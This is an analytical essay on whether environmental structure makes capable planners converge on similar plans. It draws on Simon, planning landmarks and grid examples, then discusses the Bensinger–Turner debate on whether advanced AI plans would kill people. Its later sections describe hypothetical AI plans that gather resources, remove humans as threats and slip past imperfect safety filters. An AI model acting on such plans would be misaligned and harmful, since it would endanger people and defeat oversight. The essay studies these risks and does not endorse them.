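# Whether the structure of the environment forces capable planners toward similar plans

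## The claim and its parts

Planners who pursue the same end under the same conditions often arrive at similar plans. One explanation is that the conditions leave few good options, so anyone able to find a good one finds roughly the same one. Economists have used this explanation to predict what firms will do without studying how the firms make decisions, and people now use it in arguments about what advanced AI systems would do. Those who reject it usually grant that conditions rule out many plans, but argue that many remain and that which one a planner picks depends on how it chooses.

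A hiker stands on one bank of a river at four in the afternoon. Her goal is to reach the village on the other side before dark. The environment is everything that determines what follows from her actions, including the width and cold of the water, the bridge upstream, the ferryman and his timetable, and when and where she starts. Her action set is everything she can do there. She can walk, wade, swim and pay a fare, but she cannot fly. A plan is either a sequence of actions meant to achieve the goal (walk up to the bridge, cross, walk back down) or a rule for choosing actions as things turn out (take the ferry if it is running, otherwise the bridge). Several plans would get her to the village. The selection rule is whatever determines which one she settles on. It includes the goal itself, and may include a fear of deep water, a habit of taking ferries, a promise to stay on the path, or the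 fact that she thought of the bridge first and looked no further.

Automated planning, the branch of computer science concerned with programs that find plans, has a compact notation for most of this. In *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues (2023) define a planning task as a tuple ⟨F, A, I, G⟩. F is the set of facts that can change, A the set of actions, I the initial state and G the goal. A plan is a sequence of actions from A, and it works if it leads from I to a state in which G holds. The tuple determines which plans work but doesn't include a rule for choosing among them, so two programs given the same tuple can return different working plans. The question is how often they would do so if both were good at planning.

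### Simon's ant

Herbert Simon makes an early case for convergence by describing an ant walking home across a beach. The example appears in *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of his book *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996; first edition 1969). The ant angles to the right to ease its climb up a small dune, goes around a pebble, and stops to exchange information with another ant. Drawn on paper, its path is a series of irregular segments. Simon attributes the irregularity to the beach. The ant has a general sense of where home is and deals with each obstacle as it comes to it. He writes that another small creature with its home in the same place "might well follow a very similar path".

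Simon then proposes the same hypothesis about human thinking, that people's behaviour looks complicated largely because their surroundings are complicated. The book's opening chapter makes the general claim that when a system is well adapted to its task, "The behavior takes on the shape of the task environment." This makes it possible to predict things about a system without knowing much about how it works inside. Someone who sees Arctic snow can guess the main colour of the animals there while knowing little of their biology. An economist can often predict how a profit-maximizing firm will change its prices after a new sales tax without knowing who in the firm sets them.

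In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes an everyday version of the method. We predict what an agent will do by treating it as rational, working out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and expecting it to act accordingly. He adds that this reasoning yields a decision in many instances, but not all.

Simon's ant example supports less than it first seems to. He asks how differently a robot would behave on the same beach, but he holds the action set constant by giving the robot roughly the ant's size, means of locomotion and sharpness of senses. He also gives it some simple habits, such as climbing steep slopes obliquely and going around whatever it cannot climb, so it shares much of the ant's selection rule too. A gull has different actions available and would fly straight to a nest beside the anthill. A beetle with a different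 selection rule, such as always turning left at obstacles where the ant turned right, would take a different path across the same sand. The ant's path is also not especially good, because the ant sees only a short way ahead and, as Simon remarks, is easily trapped into deep detours. The example makes it plausible that the ground mostly determines the shape of a simple creature's path, but it does not show that the ground leaves only one sensible path to any creature clever enough to find it.

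Simon's extension to people also depends on counting a person's memory, including everything they have learned, as part of the environment to which thinking adapts. Two chess players who have studied different openings then face different environments, so the difference in their play is not evidence against his claim. If memory is instead part of the planner, as one of the things that shape the selection rule, the claim becomes stronger and easier to refute. Treating memory as part of the planner is more useful for comparing planners with different histories, and the rest of the argument assumes it.

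### The argument in three premises

The stronger claim, about capable planners in general, needs an argument of its own:

1. The environment fixes which plans succeed and at what cost.
2. A capable planner finds and chooses plans at or near the best.
3. The best plans are few, or alike.

Therefore capable planners choose similar plans.

All three premises hold in a problem that Simon uses in *From substantive to procedural rationality* to explain how economists think about rational behaviour. A shopper wants the cheapest diet that provides minimum amounts of proteins, vitamins and minerals and keeps calories within bounds. The shopper knows the price and composition of each available food. This is a linear program, which standard methods can solve exactly, and Simon says that only one solution is rational. Two shoppers who both solve the problem buy the same food, whatever their temperaments.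 Simon calls such behaviour substantively rational, and by his definition it depends on nothing about the actor except the actor's goals. Even here, the solution may not be unique. If two foods had the same price and composition, any mixture of them would do equally well.

Premise 1 is close to a truism if the planners being compared can take the same actions, but it fails if they can't. Swimming the river is a good plan for a strong swimmer and a fatal one for someone else, so whether the plan succeeds depends on the swimmer as well as the river. Other people create a subtler problem. Suppose the ferry holds six passengers and thirty hikers want to cross. How good the ferry plan is now depends on how many others choose it. The environment then favors different plans, since a hiker may do best by choosing whatever the rest have passed over. The premise still technically holds, because other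 agents count as part of the environment, but the plan's value isn't settled until everyone has chosen.

Premise 2 is false if a capable planner settles for a plan well short of the best. Simon gives the main reason to expect this, which is that some problems have a best plan that nobody can find with an acceptable amount of computing. His example is the travelling salesman, who wants the shortest route through a list of cities. Comparing every route would find it, but as the list grows there are too many routes for any computer to compare. Simon also says that expert chess players search very selectively, seldom consider as many as 100 branches before a move, and stop when they find a move that is good enough. He calls this satisficing. Computers can solve much larger problems now than when Simon was writing in the 1970s, but some problems are still beyond them. A planner that stops at the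 first satisfactory plan chooses according to where it started looking, so two equally able planners that start in different places may choose different plans. Premise 2 also fails when a planner knows the best plan and refuses it. The hiker may see an unattended rowing boat and leave it alone because it isn't hers.

If a planner counts as capable only when it chooses plans close to the best, premise 2 is true by definition and therefore uninformative. This definition leaves open whether people or AI systems are ever capable in that demanding sense on problems that matter.

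The dispute over premise 3 has an older version in the philosophy of economics. Uskali Mäki, in *Method and Appraisal in Economics, 1976-2006*, recounts how Spiro Latsis, in a 1972 article, gave the name "situational determinism" to the view that an agent's situation determines its behaviour. The view fits what Latsis called single-exit situations, in which there is only one way to go and the agent's inner workings make no difference. In a multiple-exit situation the agent has a real choice, and predicting the outcome requires studying how it decides. Latsis thought that economics had relied too heavily on single-exit situations in its theory of the firm, and he argued for an approach that took the psychology and organisation of firms seriously. He granted that the older approach could answer certain questions that its rival could not. In these terms, premise 3 is false wherever several exits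 are about equally good and lead in different directions.

Premises 2 and 3 also depend on each other. V(p) is how well a plan p serves the goal, with the environment and the action set held constant, and V* is the highest value that any plan reaches. Premise 2 is then that a capable planner picks some plan with V(p) ≥ V* − ε, where ε is the shortfall that the planner accepts or fails to notice. Premise 3 has to be true of every plan within that margin, not only the best one. Suppose a hiker can reach the village in 70 minutes by ferry, including the wait, or in 80 by the bridge. If ε is zero, every hiker who wants only to save time takes the ferry. If ε is ten minutes, both plans are within the margin, and hikers choose by habit or taste. Greater ability tends to shrink ε, which is why the argument concerns capable planners. But if quite different plans tie for the highest value, greater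 ability will not make planners choose similar ones.

Hard problems support one of the two premises and weaken the other. Few plans reach a hard goal, which supports premise 3. But a hard goal also pushes planners to the limits of their ability, where, on Simon's account, the properties of the inner system "show through". A motor with an easy task behaves as the task requires, but if the task calls for faster reversals than the motor can manage, its behaviour starts to reveal how it is built. The same may well be true of planners, so it is unsafe to assume that harder problems always produce more agreement.

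### Three strengths of the conclusion

"Similar plans" can mean at least three things, and they differ a great deal in how much evidence they require.

The strongest version of the claim is that capable planners choose the same plan. Every hiker would walk to the landing and take the five o'clock ferry, just as every shopper who solves the diet problem would buy the same basket. This version requires the strictest form of premise 3.

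A more modest reading is that the plans differ but all contain the same required steps. Some hikers take the bridge and others the ferry, but all of them pass through the gate in the village wall, because it is the only entrance. Researchers in automated planning use the word "landmark" for a fact that must become true in every successful plan. This reading applies even to planners who choose poor plans, as long as those plans succeed. Its weakness is that an observer may learn very little from a required step, as when all the plans share only the hiker's arrival on the far side of the water.

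On the weakest reading, capable planners favour the same broad kinds of means. Money, daylight and a map help with most ways of crossing a river and with most other errands, although none is strictly necessary. Instrumental convergence, the claim that most final goals make the same intermediate aims useful, is a thesis of this kind. It goes further than the three premises because it compares planners with different goals. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve similar traits, is often used as an analogy.

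Evidence for a weaker reading of the claim is not evidence for a stronger one. For example, two planners may both gather information before they act, but that is no reason to expect them to do the same thing with it.

### Levels of description

Whether two plans count as similar also depends on how finely one describes them. In *The intentional stance*, Dennett imagines Martians who watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict every movement of his fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords. They may miss that indefinitely many other movements would have placed the same order. Two such orders can be identical as transactions even if they have almost nothing in common as muscle movements.

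The mismatch can also run the other way. Abdelwahed and colleagues give examples from a standard test problem in which trucks and hoists move crates between sites. In one pair of 15-step plans, the only difference is that one plan uses the first truck throughout and the other uses the second. One common measure of similarity divides the number of actions two plans share by the number that occur in either. It gives this pair 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, because loading a crate onto a different truck counts as a different action. A measure based only on when each plan achieves its subgoals gives the pair 1, a perfect match. In a second pair, both plans consist of the same 15 actions, but one sets a certain crate down on its pallet at the tenth step, while the other leaves it hanging from the hoist until the end. The measure based on shared actions now gives a perfect match, and the one based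 on subgoals gives a score below 1.

The order of actions can matter more than it does with crates. A hiker who asks the owner and then takes the rowing boat performs the same two actions as one who takes it and then asks, but only the first gives the owner a chance to refuse beforehand.

Nobody can test a claim of convergence until its supporters say how much detail a description of a plan should include. All successful plans agree in getting the hiker across, but with enough detail no two plans are the same. The sensible level of detail depends on what one wants to know. Somebody worried about theft needs a description that distinguishes borrowing from stealing, but can ignore which oar went into the water first.

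### Human plans as evidence about AI

The question matters in the debate over AI because forecasters cannot yet observe systems more capable than today's. If capable planners converge on similar plans, the plans people have long used to pursue difficult goals would be evidence about the plans an advanced AI would choose for the same goals. That could be reassuring, since people have some practice at recognising and checking each other's plans. It could equally be alarming, since people with large ambitions have often gathered money and influence and worked around whoever might stop them.

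How well one could forecast an AI system's plans depends on which reading of the conclusion is true. If AI systems would choose the same plans as people, human history is a fairly detailed guide. If the plans would share only certain required steps, an overseer would know where to watch. If they would share only the kinds of means used, one could form only general expectations.

Inferring from people to machines also requires stronger premises than the bare argument does. The machine must have roughly the same set of actions available as humans, but a system that can copy itself has options no human planner has had. Premise 2 must also hold for people as well as machines. If human plans are mostly the first satisfactory ones someone found, a planner that searches further has no particular reason to repeat them, even if the best plans are few and alike.

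## Steps that every working plan must contain

An environment constrains planners most tightly when every working plan must include a certain step, such as going through the only gate in a village wall. An observer can predict that step without knowing how the planner chooses.

### Landmarks

Porteous, Sebastia and Hoffmann introduced landmarks to automated planning in *On the Extraction, Ordering, and Usage of Landmarks in Planning* (2001). *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2004) covers them more fully. A fact is a landmark of a task if every sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal, however inefficient, includes a state where the fact is true. This can be the initial or final state, and the fact may become false again later.

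Some landmarks are trivial. Every fact of the starting situation is a landmark because it is true at the start of every plan, and every part of the goal is a landmark because it is true at the end. If a task has no plan, every fact is a landmark, because no plan exists that fails to make it true. The useful landmarks are those in solvable tasks that are part of neither the starting situation nor the goal.

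*The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2010) illustrates these steps with a delivery problem. A box at location B has to reach location E in another city. Trucks move boxes within a city, but only a plane can carry them between cities, and the first city's airport is at location C. In every working plan, the box must therefore be at C at some point and in the plane later. Facts like these, which must be true at some point in every working plan, are called landmarks.

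A larger version of the problem has two planes. Neither "the box is in plane 1" nor "the box is in plane 2" is a landmark, because a plan can use the other plane. But the box must still be in one of them at some point. Planning researchers call this a disjunctive landmark, a set of facts of which at least one becomes true in every plan. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) defines action landmarks as actions that occur in every plan. Loading the box into the plane is an action landmark when there is only one plane. With two planes, neither loading action is necessary, although the box still has to pass through C.

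Anyone can produce a disjunctive landmark by listing enough alternatives. "The box is in some vehicle" is one, but it is much less informative than "the box is in plane 1 or plane 2." Someone who claims that all capable planners must take one of several routes should therefore say how many routes there are and how much they have in common.

Richter and Westphal also distinguish orders that every working plan follows from orders that are merely reasonable. It is reasonable to load the box onto the truck before driving to the airport. But a plan can send the truck to the airport empty, bring it back for the box, drive out again and still work. The environment alone doesn't rule this out, so predicting that the truck will be loaded first requires assuming that the planner avoids wasted trips.

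Landmarks are also specific to one goal and one starting situation. In *Revisiting Landmarks*, Hanou, Dumančić and de Weerdt (2025) describe a truck delivering packages on a grid. Changing the target cell invalidates half of the landmarks they list. They propose more general ones, such as that a truck must carry a package before it can drop it somewhere else, and learn these from plans that solved earlier problems. These general landmarks apply to far more cases but give less detail about each.

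### How hard landmarks are to find

Hoffmann and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, with no limit on time. Nobody knows a fast method that works for all cases of such a problem, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Finding all the landmarks of a task is at least as hard.

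Porteous and colleagues sketch why it is hard to decide whether a fact is a landmark, meaning that every working plan must make it true at some point. They start with an arbitrary planning task and add a bypass, an extra route that always reaches the goal but makes a new fact L true along the way. If the original task had a plan, that plan still works and avoids L, so L is not a landmark. Otherwise, every plan must use the bypass, and L is a landmark. A quick way to recognise landmarks would therefore also be a quick way to tell whether any given planning task can be solved.

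An observer who knows the rules, the starting situation and the goal may be unable to work out which steps a planner cannot avoid. In the worst case, this is as hard as finding out whether a plan exists. The observer's most likely mistake is to call a step unavoidable because every known plan contains it. A single new plan without that step would refute the claim, and a planner that searches further than the observer is most likely to find one.

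Limiting the length of plans makes the question somewhat easier. Speck, Hecher and colleagues (2025) show in *Counting and Reasoning with Plans* that deciding whether an action occurs in every plan up to a moderate length is coNP-complete. A "no" can be proved by giving one such plan without the action, which is quick to check, but a "yes" may have no short proof.

These are worst cases, and partial methods do well on many practical problems. Porteous and colleagues test whether L is a landmark by removing every action that could make L true and assuming that no action makes a fact false. In this simplified task, a truck that drives from B to C counts as being in both places afterwards, so the goal is easier to reach than it really is. If the goal is still out of reach, L must be a landmark of the real task. The test is fast and every landmark it finds is real, but it misses some. Keyder,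 Richter and Helmert, in *Sound and Complete Landmarks for And/Or Graphs*, characterise the complete set of causal landmarks in the simplified task, which are roughly those that a later action or the goal depends on. A procedure can find this set in polynomial time.

Pereira and colleagues use landmarks to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. One of their methods scores each candidate goal by the share of its known landmarks that the agent has already achieved. Gusmão, Pereira and Meneguzzi (2020), in *The More the Merrier?!*, tested this method with five ways of extracting landmarks. When the observer saw only 10% of the agent's actions, the right goal was among the top-scoring ones in 63% of problems with the largest set of landmarks, which averaged 36.9 landmarks, and in 67% with a smaller set, which averaged 20.6. With 70% of the actions visible, both figures were above 96%. Extra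 landmarks may add little if several candidate goals share them, since an agent that achieves one could be pursuing any of those goals.

### A grid with one gap

Plans that must share some steps can still differ in many ways. For example, a walker starts at (0,0) and wants to reach (10,10), moving one step right or one step up at a time. Every path has 20 moves, ten right and ten up, which can come in any order, so there are C(20,10) = 184,756 paths. All the paths are equally short, and the only points that lie on all of them are the start and the end.

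After ten moves the walker is always at one of the eleven points where x + y = 10. These points form a disjunctive landmark, though a weak one. If a wall runs along that line with a single gap at (5,5), every path must pass through the gap, so the gap is a landmark. There are C(10,5) = 252 ways to reach the gap and 252 ways to go on from it, which makes 252 × 252 = 63,504 paths.

The wall lets an observer predict exactly where a successful walker will be after ten moves, but walkers can still take very different routes. One walker can go up the left side to (0,5), right to the gap, up to (5,10) and then right to the end. Another can go right to (5,0), up to the gap, right to (10,5) and then up to the end. Their paths share only the start, the gap and the end.

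If the walker can cross the wall anywhere, all 184,756 paths are available again and the gap is no longer a landmark, though 63,504 of the paths (34%) still pass through it. Speck and colleagues define a similar share for actions, as the fraction of plans up to a given length that contain the action. An action landmark has a share of 1 because every one of those plans contains it.

The 34% is the share of paths that go through the gap. It is also the walker's probability of using the gap only if she is equally likely to choose any path. A walker who tosses a fair coin before each of her first ten moves reaches (5,5) with probability 252/1,024, or about 25%. A walker who keeps going right until she reaches the edge never comes near it. When a step is optional, even if it is common, whether a planner takes it depends on how she chooses among plans. Predictions based on what most plans contain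 therefore need a separate argument about how planners choose.

Standard planning problems often allow even more plans than the grid. Speck and colleagues counted plans for a large set of benchmark tasks. Among the tasks whose plans they or rival programs could count, the median task had over 100 plans no longer than the best length they had for it. With a limit 50% higher, the median was over a million and the largest count was above 10²¹. The two medians cover different tasks because higher limits made counting harder. The counts also include plans that differ only by swapping two identical trucks or reordering unrelated actions, so they overstate how many substantially different ways there are to succeed.

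### What new actions do to landmarks

The walker who can cross the wall illustrates a general result. Let A be a planner's original action set and A′ a larger one that contains all of A. Keep the starting situation, the goal and the effects of the old actions the same. Every plan that worked with A still works with A′, since the planner can ignore its new actions. So

Plans(A) ⊆ Plans(A′).

A landmark for A′ becomes true in every plan in the larger set. It must then become true in every plan in the smaller set as well, and so

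Landmarks(A′) ⊆ Landmarks(A).

New actions can remove landmarks or leave them alone, but they cannot create any. The same reasoning covers action landmarks and disjunctive ones.

When an observer is unsure what a planner can do, it is safer to overestimate its abilities when looking for landmarks, the steps that every working plan must contain. If she credits the planner with every ability it has and a few that it lacks, any landmark she finds is genuine, because removing the extra abilities cannot make an unavoidable step avoidable. If she overlooks a real ability, some of her landmarks may be false. The drawback of overestimating is that she may find few landmarks or none.

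The condition that everything else stays the same is hard to meet. If hikers learn to swim and the ferryman quits for lack of passengers, plans that relied on the ferry no longer work, and the bridge may become unavoidable for a hiker with heavy luggage. This does not contradict the result, because the ferryman is part of the environment and the environment has changed. But other people often respond when planners gain abilities, so the result alone cannot settle real cases.

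An impossible task has no plans, so by the formal definition every fact is a landmark of it. An ability that makes the task possible can therefore only remove landmarks, but in ordinary terms it may well introduce the first required step. If a river has no bridge or ferry and is too cold to swim, learning to build a raft makes the crossing possible, and everyone who crosses must build one.

### Why the cheapest plans can converge

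The result about added actions covers all working plans, including very bad ones. A capable planner is more likely to choose one of the shortest plans, and these can share a step that other plans lack. In an example from Porteous and colleagues, a road map allows travel from A to D through E in two moves, or through B and C in three. The shortest plan goes through E, but E is not a landmark because the longer route also works.

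New actions can create steps that all optimal plans share. If the best plan that uses a new action is worse than the best old plan, the optimal plans stay the same. If the two are equally good, the old optimal plans remain and others join them, so any step they shared may stop being shared. If the new plan is better, every optimal plan uses a new action, and when only one action is new, they all contain it.

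The grid can show all three cases. The tunnel is a one-way passage from (2,3) to (8,7), and a diagonal move goes one step right and one step up at once. In the table, an ordinary move, a trip through the tunnel and a diagonal move each count as 1.

| Terrain and abilities | Working plans | Cheapest plans | Their cost | Points they all share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid, moving right or up | 184,756 | 184,756 | 20 | Start and end |
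| Wall with one gap | 63,504 | 63,504 | 20 | Start, gap and end |
| Wall, crossing anywhere at no extra cost | 184,756 | 184,756 | 20 | Start and end |
| Wall, crossing outside the gap costs 1 extra | 184,756 | 63,504 | 20 | Start, gap and end |
| Open grid with the tunnel | 184,856 | 100 | 11 | Start, both tunnel mouths and end |
| Open grid with diagonal moves | 8,097,453 | 1 | 10 | All eleven points on the path |

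Being able to cross the wall with no extra effort makes the least-effort plans more varied. If crossing takes even a little extra effort, the gap is still no longer a landmark, because a plan can work without it, but every least-effort plan goes through it. The tunnel makes the least-effort plans more alike, because there are only ten ways to reach its entrance and ten ways to go on from its exit. Diagonal moves increase the number of working plans more than fortyfold but leave only one that takes the least effort. A new ability can therefore make plans more varied or more alike, and predicting which requires knowing how much effort the ability takes as well as what it makes possible.

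The answer also depends on how much waste the planner tolerates. Without the tunnel the best path costs 20, so even a walker who accepts a cost up to eight above the best takes the tunnel. Much less tolerance is needed to allow alternatives to the single diagonal path. A walker who accepts a cost of 11 instead of 10 has 110 more plans to choose from, each with nine diagonal moves, one move right and one move up. A big saving can lead even fairly careless planners to similar plans, whereas a small one affects only those who look for the very best plan and can find it.

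### How alike two plans are

How similar those 110 extra plans are to the shortest path can depend on how similarity is measured. One of them starts with a step right, makes nine diagonal moves and ends with a step up. It is never more than one step away from the shortest path, so the two look almost the same by location. But they share only the start and the end, 2 of the 21 points that lie on either path, so by that measure they look almost unrelated.

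Researchers in diverse planning, who write programs that produce several different plans for one task, have to choose how to measure the difference between plans. *Planning with Partial Preference Models* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2011) covers the case where a program does not know what its user prefers and offers her a small set of plans. It compares plans by their actions, the states they pass through, or their causal links. A causal link records that one action brings about a fact that another action needs, as when buying a ticket allows a hiker to board the ferry.

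Comparing plans by their actions requires no knowledge of the problem, but it treats two actions with the same effect as different and usually ignores order. Comparing the states that plans pass through works even for plans written in quite different forms, including rules that respond to events, but it requires simulating the plans. Comparing causal links shows how the parts of a plan depend on one another, but it requires a description of what every action needs and does.

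Comparing actions and comparing subgoals led to opposite conclusions about which of Abdelwahed and colleagues' two pairs of crate-moving plans is more alike. When states are compared, the pair with different trucks scores 0.79 and the pair with a different order of actions scores 0.81, so this measure barely separates them. The state score also depends on how much of the description concerns trucks. If the description recorded more facts about each truck and no more about the crates, the pair with different trucks would score lower, although the crates would move exactly as before.

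Timing can distort a comparison of states as well. *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016) uses a measure that compares two plans' states in order, first with first and second with second, and counts any states left over in the longer plan as completely different. If two hikers walk the same route but one pauses at the start, they are in different places at nearly every step. This measure would rate their plans as very different, while one that compared only the places visited would show no difference.

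The choice of measure depends on what the comparison is for. One use that Nguyen and colleagues describe is computer security, where analysts know little about the attacker's goals, abilities or habits, so they study a set of possible attack plans to prepare defences against more than one kind of attack. Two attacks that run the same commands from different machines may call for the same defence, even if comparing their actions shows little overlap. A difference in order can be decisive if the defender can act only before a certain step.

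A landmark is therefore no evidence that plans are alike in other respects, and a high similarity score for two plans does not show that the environment required any of the steps they share. The two walkers who keep to opposite sides of the grid both pass through the only gap, but their paths share just 3 of the 39 points they cover between them, a score of 0.08. In the open grid, where every point between the start and the end can be avoided, two paths that differ in a single corner share 20 of 22 points and score 0.91.

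## Whether most successful plans for one hard goal are alike

A feature that most working plans share is weaker evidence of what a planner will do than a landmark, which every working plan shares. Some people nevertheless draw a strong conclusion about advanced AI from such a feature. They think that most ways of achieving a very hard goal would kill people, and conclude that the danger comes from the goal's difficulty and hardly depends on what kind of system pursues it.

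### Bensinger's random plan

Rob Bensinger set out the argument in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He imagines drawing a plan at random, weighted by length, from all the plans anyone could write in some formal language. We know only that the plan would achieve some technological goal beyond human ability, such as fast whole-brain emulation, a program that reproduces the workings of a human brain at high speed. He thinks that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone.

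He gives three reasons. Inventing brain emulation is so hard that success usually requires enough new knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it includes gathering resources and removing threats, which help with almost any goal. Finally, people's bodies and the food, water and air they need are resources, and people are potential threats because they could build a rival AI with a different plan.

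The first reason shows that a successful planner could do great harm, not that it would. The second explains why a planner that wants the best possible chance of success might take far more than the task needs. It doesn't follow that most successful plans do this, since a plan can succeed without having the best possible chance. The third connects the other two to human deaths, but only for plans that take so much that people cannot survive or that involve removing people as threats.

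Bensinger says his claim is true of the vast majority of such plans but not all of them, which means that killing people is not a landmark of the goal. He still locates the danger "in the task itself". Zack Davis made the same point in a group discussion, calling instrumental convergence "a fact about reality (about the space of possible plans), not AI psychology".

Bensinger needs a further claim to get from random plans to real AI systems. He says that current machine learning is on track to produce things that are, in the ways that matter, more like random plans than like the plans of a civilisation of John von Neumanns (von Neumann was an exceptionally gifted mathematician), though he concedes in a footnote that neither is a particularly good approximation of a machine-learning system. He thinks people are optimistic about plans because the plans are weak or because human minds produced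 them, and he expects neither to be true of future AI.

### Most goals and most plans

Alex Turner, who wrote his doctorate on where instrumental convergence comes from, replied to Davis and Bensinger in January 2026, arguing that nobody can predict dangerous plans without assuming something about how the system chooses. He does not argue that advanced AI would be safe. He uses "AI psychology" for anything that affects how an AI system works out its next action, including its goals, rules of thumb and way of searching, which is very nearly what the selection rule covers.

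Turner first distinguishes instrumental convergence, a claim about most goals, from what he calls success-conditioned convergence, the claim that most plans that achieve a given hard goal involve dangerous behaviour. Bensinger's claim about a random plan is of the second kind, because it concerns the many plans that would achieve one goal.

The grid with the tunnel shows that the same step can be useful for many goals even when most plans for each goal leave it out. A walker who wants the shortest path takes the tunnel to every destination beyond its exit, but only 100 of the 184,856 paths from (0,0) to (10,10) use it.

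Turner uses a hallway to illustrate what the environment does determine. He stands in the middle with a few minutes to act. A one-way door at one end leads to crates of apples, and a one-way door at the other leads to baskets of bananas. Whether he enters a room, and which one, depends on him. But no plan lets him eat both fruits in the time he has, whatever he wants and however he thinks.

The same division applies to the random plan. What a random successful plan would probably do depends on how it is drawn. Bensinger's procedure weights plans by length and discards those that would fail. Turner argues that using this procedure to predict an AI system's behaviour assumes that the system generates and selects plans in much the same way. A system that is averse to lying and one that hates people would choose different plans from the same set.

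Part of Turner's conclusion is true by definition. If "psychology" includes everything that affects which plan a system picks, then the plan it picks must depend on its psychology. A commenter on his essay observed that Turner uses the term to describe how likely each way of behaving is at the outset, more than how a system makes decisions. A system that can never take an unsafe action is one for which unsafe behaviour has probability zero. On this reading, Turner has correctly shown that a prediction needs probabilities over plans, but he has not shown what those probabilities are.

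Bensinger writes that a safe system would need internal machinery that draws from a much narrower range of plans, ones still powerful enough to succeed but far less dangerous. So despite his phrase "in the task itself", he accepts that a different selection rule would produce different plans. He and Turner disagree mainly about how unusual such a rule would have to be, and whether it makes sense to blame the task when a system lacks one.

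### The alignment tax

Turner uses the alignment tax to describe what the environment contributes. Let P(p) be the probability that plan p succeeds. One planner chooses whichever plan has the highest P(p). Another discards every unsafe plan first and then chooses the likeliest to succeed among the rest. Turner assumes, for the sake of argument, that its test for safety is correct. The tax is the difference in their chances of success:

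tax = (highest P(p) among all plans) − (highest P(p) among safe plans).

At one extreme, no safe plan can succeed. Turner's example is the goal of torturing everyone forever. Harm is a landmark of that goal, so a planner can avoid it only by not pursuing the goal. He notes that neither Davis nor Bensinger thinks goals like brain emulation are of this kind. At the other extreme, safe plans are easy to find and a planner gives up nothing by using them, so any danger comes from the selection rule alone. Between these extremes, the environment determines how much a planner must give up to be safe, and the selection rule determines whether it still chooses a safe plan.

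Suppose 1,000 plans could achieve a hard goal and 990 of them are harmful. If the best harmful plan succeeds 90% of the time and the best safe plan succeeds 70% of the time, the alignment tax is 20 percentage points.

| How the planner chooses | Chance that its plan is harmful | Chance that its plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Picks any of the 1,000 at random | 99% | Depends on the plan, at most 90% |
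| Maximises the chance of success | 100% | 90% |
| Refuses harm, then maximises the chance of success | 0% | 70% |

The random sampler ends up with a harmful plan because most plans are harmful, while the success maximiser chooses one because the most reliable plan is harmful. If the best safe plan worked 91% of the time, the maximiser would choose it, even though 99% of the plans would still be harmful. With 990 safe plans and ten harmful ones, it would still choose a harmful plan if that plan were the most reliable.

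A planner can also care about harm without refusing it outright. Suppose it subtracts a fixed penalty from the score of any harmful plan. It takes the safe plan if the penalty is more than 20 points and the harmful plan if the penalty is smaller. The higher the tax, the stronger the planner's aversion to harm must be for it to choose the safe plan.

Even so, the number of harmful plans can matter a lot, because the rarer safe plans are, the better a planner has to be at recognising them. Turner mentions a system with an imperfect safety filter, which might reject a dangerous plan and keep looking until it found a safe one that works. Suppose such a system draws plans at random from the 1,000, lets every safe plan through and catches 99% of the harmful ones. On average, about ten of the 990 harmful plans would get past the filter, along with the ten safe ones, so the plan it accepts would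 be harmful about half the time. To bring that down to 1%, the filter could miss only about one harmful plan in 10,000.

The number of harmful plans also matters if harm and reliability are unrelated, because the most reliable of the 1,000 plans then has a 99% chance of being one of the 990 harmful ones. Turner allows that someone might reasonably conjecture that optimising a system hard for success might, by default, produce a planner that selects dangerous plans, in large part because unsafe plans are so common. He leaves open whether this is true. The conjecture is weaker than the claim that the space of plans is dangerous by itself, because it includes a premise about what training produces.

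One could also argue that developers have a commercial reason to build success maximisers when the tax is high. Turner answers that this is an argument about economic competition, and that it still requires reasoning about how AI systems choose. That seems fair, but if buyers reward success and seldom notice harm, competition could favour a dangerous selection rule even if the task does not require one.

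### Gas in two containers

A commenter on Turner's essay thought Turner had dismissed the claim about most plans too quickly. The commenter imagined two equal containers of gas with an open sliding door between them. Someone closes the door, hoping to trap more than 55% of the particles on one side. This will fail, and a good first explanation is that almost every arrangement of the particles splits them nearly evenly between the containers. It is a good explanation even though, in principle, a device could track the particles and move the door quickly enough to let them through in only one direction.

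If a container holds 100 particles, each equally likely to be on either side, one side has more than 55 of them about 27% of the time. With 10,000 particles, the chance that one side has more than 55% is below one in 10²², and a real container holds far more than 10,000 particles. Exactly when or how fast someone closes the door therefore makes no practical difference.

Most programs that lead to brain emulation might be lethal for much the same reason that the gas stays evenly spread. Real AI systems would then kill people, and it would be little comfort that some conceivable system would choose better. The commenter did not claim that this is so, and thought it equally plausible beforehand that the comparison fails. They objected that Turner's essay gave no good reason to think it fails. The essay pointed out that a safer way of choosing is possible in principle, but an uneven arrangement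 of the gas is also possible in principle.

Turner replied that even if most such programs kill people, it is wrong to attribute this to the programs rather than to the way people generate them. He also said that psychology may matter in practice as well as in principle, depending on the task and its alignment tax. The commenter agreed that the way of generating programs matters, but thought it fair to talk about the space of programs itself, as long as everyone understands that each program up to a certain length counts equally. They were largely debating what counts as an explanation. Both accept that a planner could in principle choose differently, and neither claims to know how often real planners would.

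The gas explanation works because ordinary ways of closing a door do not depend on where the particles are. A planner that succeeds in producing a brain emulation, however, has already found something extremely rare, because almost every sequence of actions fails to produce one. Rarity alone therefore does not put plans out of its reach. The comparison holds only if the planner is highly selective about success and nearly indifferent to harm.

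Bensinger gives a reason to fear that combination. Developers can measure whether a system completes tasks, but they can't show it real examples of an AI killing people and train it to avoid them, so they have to rely on flawed substitutes. Whether those substitutes are good enough to make a system avoid harm on much harder problems is an empirical question, as is the size of the alignment tax for any real goal, and counting plans can't answer either one.

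### Whether lethal plans dominate the sample

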